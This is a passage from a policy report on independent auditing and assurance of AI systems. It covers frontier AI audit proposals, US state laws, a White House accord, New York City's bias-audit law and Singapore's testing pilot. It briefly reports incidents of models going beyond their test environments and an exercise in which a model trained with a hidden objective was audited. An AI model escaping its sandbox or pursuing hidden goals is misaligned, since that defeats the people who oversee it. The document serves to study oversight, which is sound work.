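The Forum's report agrees with Brundage and colleagues that there are few capable assessors and no technical standards for these tests, but they disagree over who should control the work. In the Forum's account, outsiders complement internal work, and developers bring them in "where appropriate", at the times and depths the developers consider most useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors choose their own methods, widen an inquiry when they find something, and examine parts of the company that the developer had not offered to show them. The Forum's report leaves broader auditing out of its scope, so it isn't a direct reply to that paper. But a developer could follow all of the report and never have an outsider examine a model that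 it uses only internally.

Outside experts who work as extra staff for a developer don't provide an independent check. If a developer hires a biologist to design a test under its direction, the biologist is doing first-party work, even if the developer calls it external in its report.

Outside assessment can go wrong even when the assessors are independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists eight factors for effective assessment and warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most serious causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists as a benefit for developers that an audit can serve as evidence in court that they took reasonable care. This might protect companies more than the public if, for example, a company used a narrow AAL-1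 audit of one product to defend itself after a different product had caused harm.

Some proposals now under discussion in the United States would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would license private bodies to certify models, have a public body approve a model before release, or place outsiders inside the companies. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), all of them face the same problem, which is that there is little agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

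### Federal testing and state laws

The US government has tested frontier models by agreement since 2024. In August of that year, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the center access to major new models before and after release. Brundage and colleagues credit CAISI and its British counterpart with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

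These tests examine models, not the companies behind them, and depend on the developer's consent, so they are not audits in the paper's sense. CAISI could do much more with a larger staff and legal powers, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They would also rather not give one institution so much power over AI. They therefore prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in accountancy.

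The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws on outside audits that three states passed in 2026. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on them.

Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access, record keeping and publishing results. Developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it annually, and report on new or modified frontier models before deploying them. Auditors can therefore check a developer against its published plan, though the developer writes that plan itself.

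California started by regulating the auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the US lawmakers' term for these assessors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits, which is much stricter than the UK's planned voluntary register. How reliably registration indicates an auditor's competence will depend heavily on the standards, which the working groups still have to write.

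Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study, in which a legislative commission is to recommend how the state could license these organisations. Lawmakers could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

The state laws fit together poorly. Illinois requires audits but has no licensed profession to do them. California is creating such a profession but doesn't impose the same general duty to hire from it, and Virginia is still considering the matter. A developer that operates in all three states could hire an auditor who satisfies Illinois but may not offer the same service in California.

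### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the main commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon, which also have safety policies for frontier models, did not sign.

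*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies accepted. The first is internal controls, which will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses them. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

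As written, this covers some of what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for. It applies to training, so it includes models not yet on sale, and it covers a company's controls as well as its models. But it creates no legal duty, though its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

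It also had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

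### Auditors before standards

The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they might audit against. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the January commitment is to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". These are rules for what a company's controls must do, not for how much evidence auditors must collect or how independent they must be. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but on January 31 an auditor may still have no common basis for comparing companies.

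The order harms some parts of an audit less than others. Auditors can verify a factual claim without a shared standard. If a company says that it ran its cyberattack tests on every version before release, they can check its records. They can also check whether a company followed its own published policy. But the Accord calls for them to assess whether controls are working, which requires a definition of "working". If a filter stops 95 of every 100 attempts to misuse a model, one auditor could call it effective and another could call it inadequate because five got through.

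Hiring the auditor first could even improve the standards. An experienced auditor will notice that a rule such as "monitor models appropriately" can't be checked, and can tell the company while it is still drafting. But an auditor who then helps write the replacement risks later judging its own work. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to avoid this conflict. Auditors could avoid it too by pointing out which draft rules they couldn't test and leaving the company to rewrite them.

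The short schedule limits what the first audits can show. An auditor who starts on January 1 has 30 days before the end of the month, about enough for a short AAL-1 audit of one system. If the board committee meets on time, it will have at best a limited report on controls whose minimum standards are new. Six companies will also be looking for auditors at the same time, and there are few auditors in the field. A developer could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and settling the scope later.

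### Who counts as an auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord calls for independent assessment without defining independence, the necessary qualifications or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole company.

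Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, so the proposed remedies deserve close scrutiny. Some, such as disclosing commercial ties before the work begins and submitting to independent quality review, would burden Schellman as much as its competitors. But another remedy is minimum qualifications, and whoever defines them decides who can compete. Requiring experience with accounting and security controls would suit established firms and might exclude a small research group that is better at finding out what a model can do. Desai accepts that an audit needs both kinds of expertise.

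People who don't sell audits also criticize the Accord. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wheeler (2026) objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Strict rules on independence would be hard to apply at once. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares in those companies. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit but let them do specific technical work on one if they disclosed the stake. This rule would still leave awkward cases, since former employees of a private company can't always sell their shares, and most pension savers own a little of Google through an index fund.

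The best argument for starting audits anyway is that standards need to be based on experience. A committee writing rules now for auditing a frontier developer would have only a handful of examples to learn from. It wouldn't know which documents matter, how often companies refuse access, or how much a model can change before earlier test results stop holding. Auditors could answer the last question with data by repeating their tests after each update. Waiting also has risks. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States required approval of new medicines only after a poisonous one killed more than 100 people in 1937.

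They also describe early habits of access and disclosure as a kind of "soft law", which shapes what later regulators can realistically demand. If the first audits under the Accord give auditors deep access, a later law can require the same without much resistance. But if those audits consist of a few interviews and a slide presentation, companies can say that this is what an audit normally involves.

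People who write standards can use the experience gained from audits only if it reaches them. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so six companies could each learn a great deal in 2027 without anyone else benefiting. Illinois's rules on publishing audit results could do more for future standards, depending on how much developers may redact.

The signatories can do better without waiting for a law or a committee. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has already produced a first standard for such work, AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and forbids pay that depends on the result. A company could write those terms into the contract it has to sign by December 31, along with a requirement to publish the audit's scope, its assurance level and anything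 the auditors asked for and didn't get. This would reveal no trade secrets and would let outsiders tell a serious audit from a hurried one.

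## What is known about whether assurance works

Publishing an audit's scope and limits lets outsiders judge how thorough it was, but even a thorough audit can fail to reduce harm. Assurance reduces harm only if assessors find the faults that matter, suppliers fix them and the fixes last. Researchers could check this with four tests, explained here using the CV-ranking tool.

A researcher can test whether auditors agree by having several firms audit the same version of each tool, without seeing each other's work, and comparing their verdicts. Counting the matches is misleading, because two firms that each pass 80% of tools at random will agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 84%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

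Firms that share a bad method can all reach the same wrong conclusion, so another test uses planted faults. An engineer alters some copies of the tool, for example to mark down anyone with a career break, and auditors have to identify the faulty copies. The engineer leaves other copies unaltered so that an auditor can't get full marks by failing every copy.

It also matters whether clients fix what auditors find. Someone has to check whether the fault has gone instead of relying on the supplier's promise, and check again after the next update.

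The last test is whether applicants fare better with audited tools than with similar unaudited ones. Suppliers who volunteer for audits may already be more careful than others, so a fair comparison would choose at random which tools to audit.

The losses at each step compound. If auditors find 60% of serious faults, suppliers fix 70% of those, and 80% of the fixes last, the audits remove only about 34% of serious faults.

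### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the requirement, Local Law 144, since July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates (DCWP, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*).

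An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

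If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so both groups have a ratio of 1. If 15 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the women's ratio is 0.33.

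Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't make employers fix a biased tool. It relies on job seekers to read the published audits and avoid employers that use unfair tools, which is supposed to give employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers in case the searches had missed anything.

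The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice. Eleven employers had published both.

The lack of a report from about 95% of the employers doesn't prove that they broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it is keeping secret or has posted where nobody can find it. A missing notice may have gone to candidates by email or post. Only some of these would be breaches, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. The researchers call this "null compliance".

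Much of the uncertainty comes from how DCWP defines the tools the law covers. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same ranking tool and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Like counts of AI incidents, the 18 reports have no denominator, because outsiders don't know how many employers should have published one.

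The published reports were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. At $1,500 a day, the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but their data are consistent with it.

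### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This may be consistent with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386, because one report can contain about 30 ratios and a single low one puts an audit in the 53%.

Some low ratios will also be due to chance. Suppose a tool treats everyone alike and advances half of all applicants. If the comparison group's selection rate is 50%, a group of 50 people still has a 6% chance of a rate below 40%, which would put its ratio below 0.8. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one low ratio is about 46%. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but the audit then often contains no information about Native American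 or Pacific Islander applicants.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants were spread across groups in the same way as the others, the figure would be 28%.

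Auditors also applied the rules differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. Most of these auditors seem to have left out some groups when choosing the comparison group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules also leave larger questions to the auditor, such as how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so those audits revealed nothing about the tool.

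Gerchick and colleagues looked for employers and vendors with reports from both 2023 and 2024 to find out whether tools were becoming fairer. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor from 2024. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the first report, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether the tool had changed. A better ratio in 2024 could therefore reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

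### Checking the enforcer

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same material. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

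The 17 are potential problems rather than proven breaches, and both teams reviewed published documents without testing the tools. Even so, such a wide gap means DCWP's low count was poor evidence that employers were complying. DCWP also relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

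DCWP accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). If DCWP asked employers which tools they use and how much weight they give them, it could find out how many employers the law covers, which the researchers couldn't.

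### Carnegie Mellon's framework

A bias audit under Local Law 144 only has to cover a few statistics. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, have designed a much broader procedure with four parts. The first is a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, from the business case to monitoring. The second is a set of interview questions that helps assessors find out whether those people did their jobs. The third is a "maturity matrix" that describes poor and good practice at each stage. Assessors use it to grade both the process and the results as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The fourth is a template for the report, which gives the system one of four overall grades, including one for cases where the assessors didn't get enough access to judge.

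The researchers tried the framework on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large company about a tool for tagging business documents, and seven at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance. The company had already abandoned its tool. One interviewee said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for", and the researchers argue that an assessment at the start would have reduced the cost of the failure. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

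Six experts in auditing and governance, recruited through professional contacts and referrals, then gave their opinions of the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it was comprehensive and expected it to be usable. Three warned of possible errors, including from assessors judging the same evidence differently. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

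These usability findings suggest that assessors could follow the framework and that experts expect it to help. But a procedure can be clear, complete and easy to follow and still miss the fault that harms people. The experts hadn't used the framework, and the researchers had drawn on the first system to design the matrix, so the matrix's success on that system isn't independent evidence. The researchers also didn't collect data on how well either system performed, so the half of the framework that deals with results remains largely untested.

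Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They write that proving effectiveness would take a randomised study in which organisations act on the recommendations and researchers follow the systems over time. Their funders include NIST and the accounting firm PwC, which sells AI testing, but they are unusually candid about the limits of their evidence. They cite an earlier review which found that about two-thirds of responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

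### Singapore's paired tests

Singapore has collected more experience of testing working products. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). The testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole application, not just the model inside it.

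One firm calculated impact ratios by sex and race for a tool that screens job candidates. Others tested a hospital's summaries of medical reports, an airport's chatbot for travellers, a bank's draft emails to clients and a programming assistant. Inaccurate answers were the main concern for most participants. The tests were fairly small, with most using a few hundred cases and many taking 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

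Test data caused the most trouble, with 13 of the 17 participants reporting difficulty in finding or generating the right kind. Public benchmarks were of little use except for general risks such as offensive content, because none covers a particular company's internal documents. Changi General Hospital had real patient records, but someone had to relabel them before software could use them for testing. Many testers invented cases instead. For the airport chatbot, one firm invented types of traveller and had a language model write many questions for them.

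Most testers used a language model to grade answers, and most also used human reviewers, often to check the model's grades. The hospital's case shows why experts also have to help choose the measure. A common way to score a summary gives every fact in the original the same weight, but in a colonoscopy report, a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless. The testers therefore added two checks that didn't need a language model as judge. They compared the extracted facts with a doctor's list, and ran those facts through the decision rules in the medical guidelines to see whether the recommendation followed. The foundation found that organisations understood in theory that they should involve experts early, but underestimated how much of the experts' time it would take.

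A test of a few hundred cases will usually miss rare faults. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 prompts and the prompts are independent, 300 prompts have a 3% chance of triggering it at least once, and 10,000 have a 63% chance. Catching it with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, far more than the 10,000 or so estimated by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI in a guest article in the report.

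The pilot can't show how often testers found serious faults or whether anyone fixed them, because the organisers chose not to ask for the results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it means the evidence consists of lessons about how to test, reported by the testers and their clients.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. AI Verify Foundation gives participants up to three months for testing, after which they produce a case study. The programme doesn't give regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the foundation had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, which matches the pilot's 17 plus the latest 13. The latest 13 include a hiring agent, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses, and another that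 offers children emotional support. In the same month Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers, although no one has yet measured how many faults they find.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Much stronger evidence comes from pollution audits, an older kind of audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment in Gujarat. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors who were randomly assigned and paid from a central pool reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

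The experiment by Duflo and colleagues covers most of the steps from an honest finding to less harm, with a fair comparison. However, it compared two ways of auditing plants, so the results don't show how much pollution there would have been without audits. The closest equivalent for AI would compare auditors chosen by suppliers with auditors assigned by someone else.

The same conflict of interest should arise in AI assurance, but the improvement may not be as large as in Gujarat. Gujarat had a legal limit for emissions and a regulator that could act on a bad report, whereas Local Law 144 has no limit to enforce. Measurements are also harder to repeat for AI, especially if the supplier has since replaced its model.

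One of the researchers' clues is easy to look for in AI audits. If auditors or employers adjust results to satisfy the four-fifths rule, impact ratios just above 0.8 should be much more common than ratios just below it. Anyone can check this with the data that Gerchick and colleagues have published. A shortage of ratios just below 0.8 wouldn't prove that anyone had adjusted results, though, because employers who withhold bad audits would also produce one.

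### Which tests AI assurance has passed

AI assurance hasn't fully passed any of the four tests. That doesn't mean audits fail, because hardly anyone has tried to find out.

None of the New York, Carnegie Mellon or Singapore studies compared the verdicts of rival firms that had independently assessed the same system. Two firms tested the airport chatbot in Singapore, but one simulated ordinary travellers and the other tried to provoke unsafe replies. The evidence from New York is discouraging, because auditors there disagreed even about which number to divide by. Governments including those of Australia, Kenya, South Korea and the UK have tested AI agents together. Such joint tests would be a good opportunity to measure agreement, but their main aim was to improve test methods, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across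 domains*.

In 2025 Anthropic published an exercise in which researchers planted a fault in a language model, by training it to pursue a hidden objective, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. This is good evidence that skilled people with deep access can find a planted fault, and that access matters. But the exercise tested only one fault in one model, and the teams were made up of researchers rather than commercial auditors on a deadline.

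Clients respond to findings, at least at first. Companies audited by the UK's data protection regulator accepted almost all of its recommendations, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City. Nobody seems to have measured what share of faults clients fix or how many of the fixes still work after an update.

The evidence is weakest on outcomes. No study described here compares people affected by assured AI systems with similar people affected by unassured ones. Wright and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to know whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination.

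### A study that could fill the gaps

One experiment can test both whether auditors agree with each other and whether they find planted faults. Researchers could build 12 versions of a CV-ranking tool, plant a serious fault in eight and leave four clean. Ten audit firms would each examine all 12 without knowing how many were faulty. Only half the firms would get the training data, to show how much that access helps.

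This would give 80 chances to find a fault and 40 to raise a false alarm. If the auditors found about 70% of the faults, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points, or more if several firms missed the same faults. At 50–100 hours per audit, as in many of Singapore's tests, the 120 audits would take 6,000–12,000 hours. Accredited laboratories already take a similar test, in which an organiser sends them all identical samples and compares their results. Singapore could make a smaller version part of its accreditation programme.

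The other two tests need a randomised trial with real suppliers. Half the suppliers, chosen at random, would have an audit immediately and the rest would have one a year later, so that all eventually get one. Randomising employers instead would be a mistake, because a supplier that fixes its tool for one customer will often fix it for all of them, including those in the comparison group.

Every three months, a separate team would run matched applications through all the tools without knowing which suppliers had already been audited. It would record the version of each tool and how often equally qualified candidates from different groups reached the shortlist. The applications would have to stay secret. Another team would check whether each fault in the audit reports had disappeared and whether it later returned. Suppliers that ignored their audit would still count as audited, because the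 trial is meant to measure what audits achieve in practice.

The main obstacle is the small number of suppliers. The trial would need about 63 suppliers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that audits narrow the average shortlisting gap between equally qualified groups by one percentage point. This assumes that the gap varies between suppliers with a standard deviation of two points. Gerchick and colleagues found only 22 vendors in all the New York audits. With 11 in each half, the trial could reliably detect only an improvement of about 2.4 points or more. Measuring every tool before random assignment and recruiting suppliers in several countries would both help.

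Most of the tools would change during the year. That would spoil a study of a particular model, but this trial would measure a way of auditing. If an audit's benefit disappeared with the next update, the quarterly checks would show it.
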